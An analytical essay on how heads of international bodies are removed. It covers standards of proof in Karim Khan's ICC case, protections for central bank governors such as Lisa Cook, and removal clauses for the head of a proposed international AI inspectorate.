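Suppose 200 heads of organisations face accusations, and 100 of them are guilty. The evidence against each falls into one of five grades. The tribunals name no percentages, so the example assumes that proof beyond reasonable doubt means at least a 95% chance of guilt, clear and convincing evidence at least 75%, and sufficient indications at least 25%. It also includes the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that guilt be more likely than not. The last two columns show the results if a decision-maker accepts evidence of each grade or better.

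| Evidence | Guilty heads | Innocent heads | Chance of guilt | Lowest standard it meets is at least | Innocent heads removed | Guilty heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 40 | 1 | 98% | Beyond reasonable doubt | 1 | 60 |
| Strong | 30 | 6 | 83% | Clear and convincing | 7 | 30 |
| Moderate | 16 | 12 | 57% | More likely than not | 19 | 14 |
| Weak | 9 | 21 | 30% | Sufficient indications (suspension only) | 40 suspended | 5 not suspended |
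| Very weak | 5 | 60 | 8% | None | – | – |

Raising the standard from clear and convincing evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt spares six innocent heads from removal but keeps 30 more guilty ones in office. Whether it is worth keeping five guilty heads to spare one innocent head depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. A guilty head who stays in office still runs the whole organisation, whereas a guilty junior employee can be moved to another department. Removing an innocent head also does wider damage, because the successor learns to avoid offending whoever made the accusation.

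The result also depends on how many accusations are true. Suppose only a fifth of the accused heads are guilty, perhaps because governments often use misconduct as a pretext, and the evidence against the guilty and the innocent is distributed as before. If decision-makers still treat strong evidence as enough, two in seven of the heads they remove are innocent, compared with one in 11 before. If they require very strong evidence, the figure returns to one in 11. This is a good argument for giving officials with powerful enemies more protection than ordinary staff.

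Better evidence can reduce mistakes without this trade-off. If a hearing turned strong evidence against 20 of the guilty heads into very strong evidence, and did not strengthen the case against any innocent head, the highest standard would remove 60 guilty heads instead of 40, and still only one innocent head.

### Whether the highest standard bound the ICC

After reports that the panel had concluded that misconduct was not established, Kenneth Roth wrote on Twitter that its judges would have to explain why they used "a criminal standard, not usually for workplace issues". Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who had advised Khan at the court, replied in Opinio Juris that the court must meet that standard before it disciplines either a staff member or an elected official. The ICC's staff regulations give the ILO tribunal jurisdiction over employment disputes, and that tribunal requires proof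 beyond reasonable doubt. Heller also pointed out that outside experts had recommended moving to the UN system, and that the court had compared the ILO and UN tribunals' standards in a 2022 report but had not moved.

Heller's argument is weakest where it moves from staff to elected officials. Michael Karnavas, a defence lawyer, objects in *The ICC at an Inflection Point* that the regulation covers staff, and a Prosecutor is not staff. He adds that the court's review of its justice system placed the removal of elected officials outside the tribunal's competence. Lawyers who represent defendants and victims at the court are not staff either, and he found no disciplinary decision against such lawyers that refers to the tribunal's standard.

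In a later post, *Weaponizing Judicial Prestige*, Karnavas accepts that the tribunal can hear some complaints from elected officials, because its Statute covers "officials" and not only staff. He argues that removal is different, because the Rome Statute has its own procedure for it and ranks above the staff regulations. He thinks an official might still complain to the tribunal that procedural errors had breached the conditions of service, though he thinks only the tribunal can say whether it would accept such a case.

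Karnavas has the better legal argument, because nothing in the ICC's rules expressly applies the tribunal's standard to a Prosecutor. Heller's position makes more sense as practical advice, because the tribunal might take the case, and its judges would then look for a finding that met their standard. They could not tell from a secret ballot what standard each of 82 governments applied. The telecommunication union lost its case over a similar gap in an appeal board's report.

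Middle East Eye's *ICC could be ordered to reinstate prosecutor if it removes him* reports that Abdul Koroma, the former international judge who advised that an appeal had good prospects, also supported the panel's use of the highest standard of proof. Karnavas notes that Koroma and Khan belong to the same London barristers' chambers. Their connection is a reason to judge Koroma's opinion by its arguments rather than his former office, though it does not make him wrong.

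Unlike Koroma, ABILA argues that a political body of 125 states "could not possibly be bound" to a criminal standard of proof, although it must follow a fair process based on evidence. It also asks the Assembly to set a standard for future cases, which would settle the matter more simply than changing tribunals. According to an Assembly of States Parties report, the court's Registry told states that the UN system covers only staff. Moving to that system would lower the standard for staff and leave a dismissed Prosecutor without even the existing, uncertain route to a tribunal.

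### Harassment claims and disciplinary charges

The human rights lawyer Danya Chaikel argued, also on Twitter, that the ILO tribunal uses a lower standard of proof for harassment. She said the tribunal considers it a legal error to assess a harassment complaint only as a possible disciplinary case. The tribunal does say this, but about a different kind of case.

A person who has suffered harassment can claim compensation from the organisation. The tribunal treats the claim as a dispute between that person and the organisation, and applies "a less onerous standard" of proof. A disciplinary charge is a dispute between the organisation and the accused, who may lose their job, and the person who reported the harassment is a witness rather than a party. FICSA's *Tip and Information Newsletter September 2020* (2020), published by a federation of international staff associations, says that requiring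 proof beyond reasonable doubt in misconduct cases has caused much confusion.

The leading example is Judgment 4207. A woman claimed compensation from the International Atomic Energy Agency for sexual harassment, and a senior official there wrongly judged her claim by the disciplinary standard. The tribunal awarded her 25,000 euros for the harassment, the delay and the harm it had caused her. Under this approach, an organisation can owe a victim money because harassment probably happened, even if it lacks the stronger proof needed to punish the alleged harasser. FIDH cites a scholar's concern that using two standards for the same conduct makes it harder to keep a workplace free of harassment.

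Heller replied to Chaikel that the three judgments she relied on were all in compensation claims. He is right that they do not lower the standard for removing a Prosecutor. But her distinction means that the panel's advice could not settle whether the ICC owed the complainant anything. By June 2026, FIDH had found no public sign that anyone at the court had decided that separate question.

### How the facts were left undecided

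FIDH also questions whether the panel should have applied any standard of proof. A standard of proof is used to find facts, and the Bureau had told the panel not to do that. But the judges could not classify facts that nobody had established. In passages that Middle East Eye quotes from leaked documents, they said the investigators had not indicated which witnesses they believed, had left inconsistencies unresolved and had not thoroughly tested "witnesses' motive or bias". The investigators' report also relied on hearsay, which the judges gave less weight.

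Laucci traces the problem to the choice of investigators. UN investigators ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred. Under UN rules, someone else must later decide whether the evidence is clear and convincing. FICSA's *The standard of proof required for termination* describes a case in which investigators found reasonable grounds to believe an allegation of rape, and the UN dismissed the staff member only after a separate disciplinary process. Laucci thinks the investigators in Khan's case failed to adapt their methods to the ILO tribunal's higher standard. Laucci may be right, but even under a lower standard, someone would have had to decide which witnesses to believe.

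ABILA blames the panel of judges for the missing findings, saying it should have sent the report back to the investigators with instructions to make them. But according to Middle East Eye, Koroma criticised the Bureau for denying the panel more time or further fact-finding, which suggests the panel may have asked. FIDH knew of no report that the panel had gone back to the investigators. If Koroma's account is right, the Bureau refused a chance to have the facts decided independently, then decided them itself.

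### What each fact-finder can test

| Fact-finder | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Documents, messages and payments, and what witnesses say in private interviews | How witnesses answer questions from the other side |
| Diplomats | Whether member states and staff will still work with the head | Which witnesses are truthful, if the diplomats only read the file |
| Panel that reads a file | Whether accounts contradict each other, and whether agreed facts meet the legal definition | Why accounts differ, and which one to believe |
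| Court that hears witnesses | Memory, motive and consistency, through questions from both sides | Evidence that a witness or government withholds |

Some cases can be decided largely on a written file. The grocery receipts in the UN case were so odd that the judges could draw a conclusion from the cards and the milk, especially as the employee had refused several chances to explain them. An allegation about what two people did in private is harder to judge this way, because a reader who finds two conflicting dates in a statement cannot ask whether the witness lied, forgot or misheard the question. Each unexplained conflict is a reason for doubt, so a panel that must apply the highest standard of proof to a file will rarely find such an allegation proved, and it will also struggle to clear an innocent official.

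Karnavas argues that the panel should have heard witnesses so that the complainant could be fully heard and Khan could have a full opportunity to rebut the allegations. He saw nothing that forbade the panel from doing so. That is hard to accept, because the Bureau had instructed the panel to stay away from fact-finding, but his criticism applies just as well to the Bureau for giving that instruction.

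Hearings also have drawbacks. The complainant in Khan's case at first declined to make even a formal complaint, and the prospect of cross-examination could deter others from coming forward. Judges can reduce the strain by sitting in private and questioning witnesses themselves. They can do little about a witness who doesn't appear, because an international court has no police to bring witnesses in.

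Lawyers who see removal as a judgment about fitness for office also object to the criminal standard of proof. Karnavas says states should ask whether the nature, gravity and credibility of the allegations, in light of all the evidence, cast enough doubt on Khan's leadership. Writers in Just Security know of no national system that decides a senior official's future solely by whether the original allegation meets a criminal standard.

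These are good arguments against the criminal standard, but they don't justify removing someone without first deciding what happened. The graver an allegation, the more doubt it casts on a leader, even if it is false, so a test based on gravity and doubt gives the accuser too much power. Governments are well placed to judge whether an organisation can survive its head's proven conduct, but they have no special ability to tell which of two witnesses is lying.

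For the head of an organisation, requiring clear and convincing evidence tested at a hearing is probably better than requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt from a written file alone. The lower standard would leave fewer guilty heads in office. The hearing would give innocent heads a chance to expose a false accusation, which they need most when a government has a motive to encourage one.

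## Whether legal protection holds against a determined government

A careful hearing protects the head of an organisation only if governments accept the result and have no easier way of getting what they want. Supporters of political removal doubt that either condition holds. They say a powerful government will remove an official it dislikes whatever the treaty says, so a court adds delay but little protection. Supporters of judicial removal answer that rules affect what governments attempt. International organisations have dismissed too few heads to settle this. Central banks offer more evidence, because they have changed governors many hundreds of times and many of their laws restrict dismissal.

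### Counting central bank governors

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws in force in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They marked each law from 0 to 1 on 16 points, covering the governor's position, control of monetary policy, the bank's objectives and its lending to the government. A law that let the executive dismiss the governor at will scored 0 on dismissal, one that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scored 0.83, and one with no provision on dismissal scored 1. That last score looks too generous after the vote to remove José Bustani, whose organisation's treaty also had no provision on dismissal.

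Since governments may ignore their laws, the three economists also counted how often governors changed. For example, eight changes in 40 years give a turnover rate of 0.2 a year, or five years per governor. Rates much above that mean governors typically leave sooner than the governments they deal with. Rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average governor lasted about 13 months.

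In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. This suggests that a law restrains a government only where officials and courts are used to obeying the law. But the study provides little evidence about dismissal clauses, because they make up only about a twentieth of the weighted legal score. A bank could score well for refusing to lend to the government even if the government could easily dismiss its governor.

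In *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, Cukierman and Webb (1995) counted how often a central bank governor left within six months of a political change, such as a new government. They found this far more common in developing countries than in industrial ones. The measure is better evidence of political removal than overall turnover, which also includes retirements.

*When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2005. It estimated how the chance of replacement varied with inflation, elections, political instability and the share of the term already served. Instability, elections and high inflation all made replacement more likely. The inflation result complicates the 1992 finding, because frequent turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause.

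Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, found that inflation rose after a governor left office early only when the government appointed an ally as the replacement. A count of dismissals misses this because it doesn't distinguish replacing an incompetent governor from replacing a stubborn one.

### Why the numbers don't settle it

Strong courts and settled party politics may lead a country to write a protective law, obey it and keep inflation low. The law then looks effective even if it has no effect on inflation. Comparing one country before and after a reform helps only a little, because governments often pass such laws when they have already decided to bring inflation down.

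Turnover data also can't distinguish an independent governor from an obedient one. Drechsel (2024), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, tried to measure pressure directly, using records of personal contacts between presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Most contacts are innocent, so he used Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the bank's chairman, Arthur Burns, to identify those that involved pressure. He found that such pressure raised prices strongly for years without increasing economic activity. Burns was protected against dismissal without cause the whole time Nixon was pressuring him.

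The cases of two central bank governors show how a government can get around strong legal protection against removal. Nigerian law required the support of two-thirds of the Senate to remove the governor. In February 2014, after Lamido Sanusi had said that billions of dollars in oil revenue were missing, President Goodluck Jonathan suspended him instead of asking the Senate to remove him. Sanusi's term had four months left. In Argentina, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed Martín Redrado by decree in January 2010. A judge reinstated him the next day, but he resigned later that month.

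National central bank governors are also an imperfect guide to the heads of international bodies. A governor faces one government and can go to a court whose orders the national police will enforce. Financial markets may react within hours to an attack on a central bank, but they do not react when an international inspector drops a visit. However, the head of an international body answers to many governments that disagree with one another, so any one of them may find it harder to organise a removal than a president who can sign a dismissal order.

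### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

The American cases of 2025 and 2026 allow a closer comparison, because one president tried to remove several officials with similar legal protection. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one until August 2025, when Donald Trump wrote to Lisa Cook that he was dismissing her. A housing regulator appointed by Trump had accused her of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage papers in 2021, the year before she joined the board. She denies fraud. Rugaber (2026) notes in *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* that her removal would let Trump's appointees gain a majority on a board he had long attacked for cutting interest rates too slowly.

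A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

The government had argued that no court could review the President's reasons and that, if one could, any concern about a governor's integrity was sufficient cause. That standard is close to loss of confidence, and Trump's letter said he lacked confidence in Cook's integrity. Cook wanted a much narrower test that excluded anything she had done before taking office. The majority rejected both positions and set "a substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged conduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the accusation shows that a governor is unfit or whether the President just wants someone more congenial.

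The government also argued that a wrongly dismissed governor could at most collect back pay later, which is roughly what Bustani received. The majority answered that this would let a president keep a governor out of office for very long periods without substantial cause, so a court may order that she stay in office while the case continues.

The majority decided the case on the narrow ground that Cook had no proper chance to reply before her dismissal. The President had posted a demand that she resign, with a link to a news article. She was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A written reply can be enough, and the majority did not require anyone independent to consider it. The ILO Administrative Tribunal went further in Bustani's case, calling for a hearing before an impartial body.

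The ruling leaves open whether Cook may keep her seat, because the justices did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether, if true, it would amount to cause. They also said the President could try again. He did within six weeks, when a White House letter gave Cook 21 days to answer, according to NOTUS's *Trump Revives Attempt to Oust Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*. She replied that any error was unintentional and that some of her papers had called one of the homes a vacation home.

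CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud by Fed Governor* reports that Trump set up a committee in October to look into the allegations. The White House called it a "committee of inquiry", the name of a panel President Taft once convened, which the majority opinion had cited as an example of more process than the law demands. Its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the official he appointed to lead the federal agency on workplace discrimination. Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that she declined in November to appear, and that the committee had reserved the right to hold her absence against her. The hearing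 was due in December.

A government that wants to remove an official can apparently learn to follow the required procedure. But it can't yet avoid the second review, in which judges would have to decide whether century-old standards of cause cover a disputed mortgage form. In mid-November 2026 Cook still held her seat, almost 15 months after the letter dismissing her.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the limits of a statute

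The law governing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, also let the President remove commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), so FTC member Rebecca Slaughter lost her case on the same day that Cook won.

The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. It considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Ballotpedia quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that lawmakers and judges may not make a President keep subordinates with whom he "cannot work". This is a pure version of the agent theory of office. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the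 same protection at the FTC.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar agencies probably now serve at the President's pleasure. The majority set the Federal Reserve apart because of its distinct history, dating back to the early national banks. The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if they had not been independent of the President. States that had opened their sites to an inspectorate might likewise say, if it later lost its protection, that they might never have given it access without that protection.

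*Cook* means that judges can enforce a "for cause" limit on removal even against a president, and can keep the official at work while they do so. Under *Slaughter*, however, the limit has no effect if a higher law overrides it. The American Constitution doesn't pose this danger to an international treaty, but the treaty's drafters can still apply the lesson by putting the protection in the treaty itself rather than in staff rules that rank below it.

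The two cases together are better evidence that enforcement matters than the cross-country studies are, because the president, the year and the wording were largely the same. The official with an enforceable rule stayed and the one without it left. But the justices protected the institution whose disruption would alarm markets most, and a president might have hesitated to defy them for that reason alone. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities, so the different outcomes in Cook and Slaughter depended on two judges.

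### Waiting for the term to end

A government that can't dismiss an official may still be able to block their reappointment. In November 1996, 14 of the 15 members of the United Nations Security Council voted to keep Boutros Boutros-Ghali as Secretary-General. The United States vetoed his reappointment, and he left when his first term ended, so a clause protecting him from removal could not have kept him in office.

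In 2005 the United States failed to block a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had publicly doubted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It found little support and eventually joined the consensus for him. The difference from the Secretary-General's case lay mostly in the voting rules, since one permanent member of the Security Council can block a Secretary-General, while no single state has a veto on the agency's Board. A treaty that sets strict grounds for dismissal but allows easy non-renewal protects an official in the first year of a term but not in the last, when governments start discussing reappointment.

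A single long term, such as the ICC Prosecutor's nine years, prevents governments from using reappointment to pressure an official. The official may still be influenced by the prospect of a later job, which a home government may be able to offer or refuse.

### Withholding money

When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the United States to stop paying its dues, which made up about 22% of the budget. The Director-General, Irina Bokova, had to freeze hiring and cut programmes. The United States did not lose its vote until two years later. Bokova kept her post throughout, so she had no dismissal to challenge, even though she had lost a large part of the budget she controlled.

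That dispute was not about Bokova, so it shows how withholding money affects an organisation, but not whether it can force out a head. The American threat to withhold money from the chemical weapons organisation was aimed at Bustani, and it helped bring about a vote. The Federal Reserve is much harder to pressure this way because it sets its own budget without Congress. The majority in *Cook* listed this among the features that insulate the bank from politics. An inspectorate that depends on annual contributions lacks that insulation, however well its treaty protects its head.

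### Sanctions and closed borders

Sanctions let one state punish an official whom it has no power to remove. The United States doesn't belong to the ICC, so it has no vote in the court's Assembly. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or certain allies, and the Treasury put Karim Khan on its list that month. The sanctions freeze any assets the person has in the United States, bar them from entering the country and forbid Americans to provide them with services. Banks and companies elsewhere often comply too, because they need access to dollars or American software.

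The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, in August 2025 over the warrant for Israel's prime minister. He told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He could still sit as a judge, but officials, including colleagues not yet sanctioned, may reasonably wonder whether the next ruling is worth losing a bank account.

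Only American judges, not the ICC, can annul an American order. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the sanctions order against two human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the ICC, because it restricted their freedom of speech. The ruling protected Americans who help the Prosecutor but left the sanctions on Khan himself in place.

The United States sanctioned Khan's deputies three months after they took over his office. Sanctions of this kind target whoever does the work, so the rule for removing a prosecutor offers almost no protection against them. The sanctions have not achieved everything the United States wants, since the judges have not withdrawn the warrants. It is much harder to know which new cases the office has decided not to bring.

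It is easier for a government to bar an official from entry than to impose sanctions. In April 2019 the United States revoked the visa of Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, who wanted to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, possibly including some by Americans. A week later, ICC judges refused to authorise the investigation, partly on the grounds that governments were unlikely to cooperate. They did not mention the visa, and appeal judges overturned the decision in 2020, so there is no proof that the pressure worked. Still, under the original reasoning, governments benefited from refusing to cooperate.

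Inspectors cannot do their job without entering the country they inspect. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. The safeguards system lets states object to individual inspectors, so the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, protested but could not overrule the decision. A state can also leave someone in post but deny them access to what they need to see, as with Latvia's central bank governor, who lacked a security clearance after his court victory.

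### Disabling the court

Governments can also act against the judges. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, heard claims by individuals against member states. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized without compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported the refusal to the summit of heads of government, which was supposed to act on it.

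Instead, the summit suspended the tribunal in 2010, ordered a review and did not reappoint the judges whose terms were ending. The following year it barred the tribunal from taking new cases, and in 2012 it decided that any new tribunal would hear only disputes between states. The tribunal had also heard dismissal claims from SADC's own employees, so its suspension over farmland left them without a court until the bloc created a separate staff tribunal in 2015.

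South Africa's Constitutional Court held in 2018 that the country's president had acted unlawfully in helping to suspend the tribunal and in signing the new protocol. The government later withdrew the signature, but the tribunal did not return.

A single government disabled the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas it took a summit of governments to disable the SADC tribunal. The Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear an appeal, and every WTO member state had to accept each appointment. The United States complained that the body created obligations nobody had agreed to and missed its deadlines. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, and openly gave his rulings as the reason. From 2017 it blocked all appointments. The body lost its quorum in December 2019, and its last member left a year later. A government that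 loses a trade case can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing, because there are no members left to hear the appeal.

Other governments, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute in 2020 in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. It covers only members that have joined, and the United States has not. Some of the American complaints had support elsewhere, so the blockade was not purely an attempt to escape adverse rulings. But the same rule would allow a blockade by a government that wanted only to escape them.

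Both courts could keep their seats filled only with the cooperation of the governments they judged. A tribunal that serves many organisations is harder to disable. The ILO Administrative Tribunal hears cases for dozens of them, so governments angry about the case of one dismissed head would have to damage the employment system of all the others or publicly withdraw their own organisation from the tribunal.

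### What a court changes when other routes stay open

| Route | Who can use it | What happens to the head | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | Enough states to block reappointment | Works until the term ends | Usually nobody |
| Withheld funds | Any large contributor | Stays, with less staff and equipment | The contributor |
| Sanctions | A state whose banks and companies matter abroad | Stays, under personal hardship | That state, including its courts |
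| Entry ban | Any state, for its own territory | Stays, but can't visit | That state; a treaty court could declare a breach |
| Disabling the court | The states that appoint judges, or one of them under a consensus rule | Loses legal protection | The same states |

Most of these methods need fewer governments than a vote of dismissal does. Removal by a court therefore protects the head of an international body well against a hostile majority, but less well against one powerful state acting alone. This counts against the larger claims for judicial removal, because its supporters usually worry about the powerful state.

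But one drawback of these methods compared with dismissal is that the head remains in office. An underfunded inspector can still publish a report about a site she was not allowed to enter, while a successor appointed after her dismissal may not want to. Most of these methods also take longer or expose the government to more blame. Non-renewal can take years, and withholding dues hurts members uninvolved in the dispute.

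If a court decides whether to remove the head of an international body, a government also can't use its funding to win members' votes for removal. In 2002 the threat of losing American funding gave the other members of the chemical weapons organisation a reason to vote Bustani out. Had judges made the decision, those members could not have traded his removal for funding. The United States could still have stopped paying, and Bustani might have resigned to save the budget. But withholding the money would have weakened an inspectorate the United States wanted to keep, with no assurance of getting a new director in return.

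## A court or a vote for the head of an AI inspectorate

The staff of an AI inspectorate might count the specialised chips that train advanced models, visit data centres and examine large training runs. As of late 2026, no international body appears to have the power to do this. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a forum called the Global Dialogue in August 2025, but neither can inspect anyone (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). The panel warned in 2026 that validating safety tests "largely depends on developer goodwill", according to The Stack. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) proposes a small UN evaluation unit. The unit would begin by inviting AI companies to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already have in London and Washington, but the companies could decline.

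Formal global agreements are becoming harder to negotiate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, so an inspectorate may be years away. Governments can at least write the clause for removing its head before they know who will hold the post and whom she will accuse.

### What the published designs provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The draft bans training runs above a set size, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General coordinates the checks. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General for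 a four-year term, renewable once, and "can recall" her. The article on the post lists no grounds for recall and provides for no hearing, suspension or review.

The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree to recall the Director-General. China could therefore block the recall of a Director-General who reports an American violation, but also of one who secretly works for China. Either government can still refuse to reappoint her, and can then keep the post empty by rejecting every candidate. Each new Council member would add another veto.

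Another draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads the power more widely. Its Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and nobody has a veto. A recall needs a two-thirds majority, but the article on the Council doesn't specify whether that means two-thirds of all members or of those voting. If it means all members, a recall takes ten votes and six states can block it. If it means those voting, seven votes could be enough, because ten members make a quorum. Stating the number in the treaty would prevent a dispute during a crisis.

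*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries and leaves the inspection of companies mostly to national regulators. Other countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. The board would reserve places for the states with the most advanced AI industries while giving the rest a voice, and it could elect staff to limited terms. The paper's section on governing the organisation doesn't cover dismissal.

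Other proposals deal mainly with institutions and powers. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, calls for international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry but does not describe who would lead them. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, discusses a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization that would monitor compliance. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to adjudicate disputes, which would help a dismissed head only if individuals, and not just states, could use it.

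*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives oversight to a network of AI safety institutes, which has no single head to remove by vote. But if the institutes are national bodies, each director depends on one government, which may be able to dismiss the director under its own law.

### Why the post is unusually exposed

The head of an AI inspectorate might have to accuse the United States or China of breaking the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, such a finding could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these attacks as narrow and targeted. An accused government would have a strong motive to discredit the head. A biased or bribed head would also be more dangerous than a bad central banker, because a false finding could help start a war. The founders therefore have reason to want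 both firmer protection for an honest head and faster removal of a corrupt one.

The nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, which helps the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers have less in common, and that some might see monitoring as a chance to learn what rival states' companies can do. Staff could learn algorithms and training methods on the job. It would therefore be easy to accuse an inspector of leaking secrets. The charge would be serious and plausible, and the accuser could withhold the proof because it is secret too.

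Scher and colleagues' draft gives the Director-General a power that resembles the offence. When the technical body tests models, she may publish detailed information if she thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The company that built the model would probably call that a leak, so a removal clause should state that using one of the treaty's powers in good faith is not misconduct.

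The inspectorate would also act quickly. A state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Council ordered an inspection, and about five days to answer another member's concern. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limit on training runs for up to 30 days. Whoever replaces her during a suspension would hold that power, so a government might care more about who is in charge for the next month than about the final verdict.

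Members can also leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. That discourages leaving, but a threat to leave could still be more powerful than the American threat to withhold money from the chemical weapons organisation in 2002. The United States is urging states to quit the International Criminal Court, according to Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*. The court has always worked without American membership, but an AI agreement without the United States or China would do little to limit the most advanced AI. Other members might therefore remove an honest inspector to keep either country in.

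### The recorded votes under other thresholds

The votes on José Bustani and Karim Khan show how much the counting rule matters. The table applies three rules to each vote, with the number of yes votes needed in brackets.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Yes share of votes cast | Yes share of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast | Absolute majority | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
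| Bustani, Executive Council, 2002 | 17, 5, 18 | 77% | 41% of 41 | Passes (15) | Fails (21) | Fails (28) |
| Bustani, Conference, 2002 | 48, 7, 43 | 87% | 33% of 145 | Passes (37) | Fails (73) | Fails (97) |
| Khan, Assembly, 2026 | 82, 13, 15 | 86% | 66% of 125 | Passes (64) | Passes (63) | Fails (84) |

The share of members that voted to remove Khan in the Assembly was twice the share that voted to remove Bustani in the Conference, though the two decisions look equally well supported when measured by votes cast. Of the three rules, only an absolute majority of members gives different outcomes in the two cases. Under that rule, Khan is removed, after an investigation and on grounds listed in the treaty, while Bustani, whose accusers had proved nothing before an impartial body, stays in office.

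Bustani might still have lost his post under a different rule, because governments would have acted differently. The United States would have needed 25 of the 43 abstaining states to vote yes, and it would surely have lobbied them harder.

Requiring two-thirds of all members gives too much weight to absence. Under that rule, Khan would have stayed in office by two votes, and 15 states did not vote. An official found to have committed serious misconduct could then keep the job because a delegate missed a flight or a state left a bill unpaid.

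An absolute majority also forces accusers to seek wide support. The court's two largest regional groups, according to Just Security, are Africa with 33 members and Latin America and the Caribbean with 28. Together they have 61 votes, two short of a majority, so no two regions can remove a Prosecutor by themselves. The article treats the breadth of support for Khan's removal as evidence that it wasn't political. Broad support does rule out a regional bloc, but a government with aid programmes and military partners on every continent can also build a broad majority.

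A high threshold gives the head less protection against a large member when the council is small. On a 15-seat council, a large member that wanted ten votes would have to persuade only nine others, and could offer each of them a great deal. Founders who want the vote itself to protect the head should give that vote to the full membership.

### How long the three cases took

| Case | Start | End | Days | Share of a four-year term |
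|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs | Ban on performing his duties, 19 February 2018 | Court of Justice annuls the ban, 26 February 2019 | 372 | 25% |
| José Bustani | Dismissal, 22 April 2002 | ILO tribunal rules, 16 July 2003 | 450 | 31% |
| Karim Khan | First report of the allegation, 3 May 2024 | Assembly removes him, 24 July 2026 | 812 | 56% |

Khan's case took the longest, although it has not produced a court ruling. If he went to the ILO tribunal on 22 October 2026, probably the last day allowed, and the judges took as long as they did over Bustani, they would rule in October 2027. Politicians can also act quickly. On 28 February 2002 the United States asked Bustani in person to resign, and the Conference dismissed him 53 days later.

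Most of the delay in Bustani's case came before the judges had all the documents. According to the dates in the ILO Administrative Tribunal's judgment, he took 88 days to file his complaint, and the two sides exchanged written arguments for more than eight months. Neither asked for a hearing. The judges adopted their decision 45 days after the last document arrived, then waited two months to deliver it in public. If each side had two weeks for each document, and the judges announced their ruling as soon as they adopted it, the same case would take about three months from filing. A case with witnesses would need longer, but a treaty could reasonably set a limit of six months.

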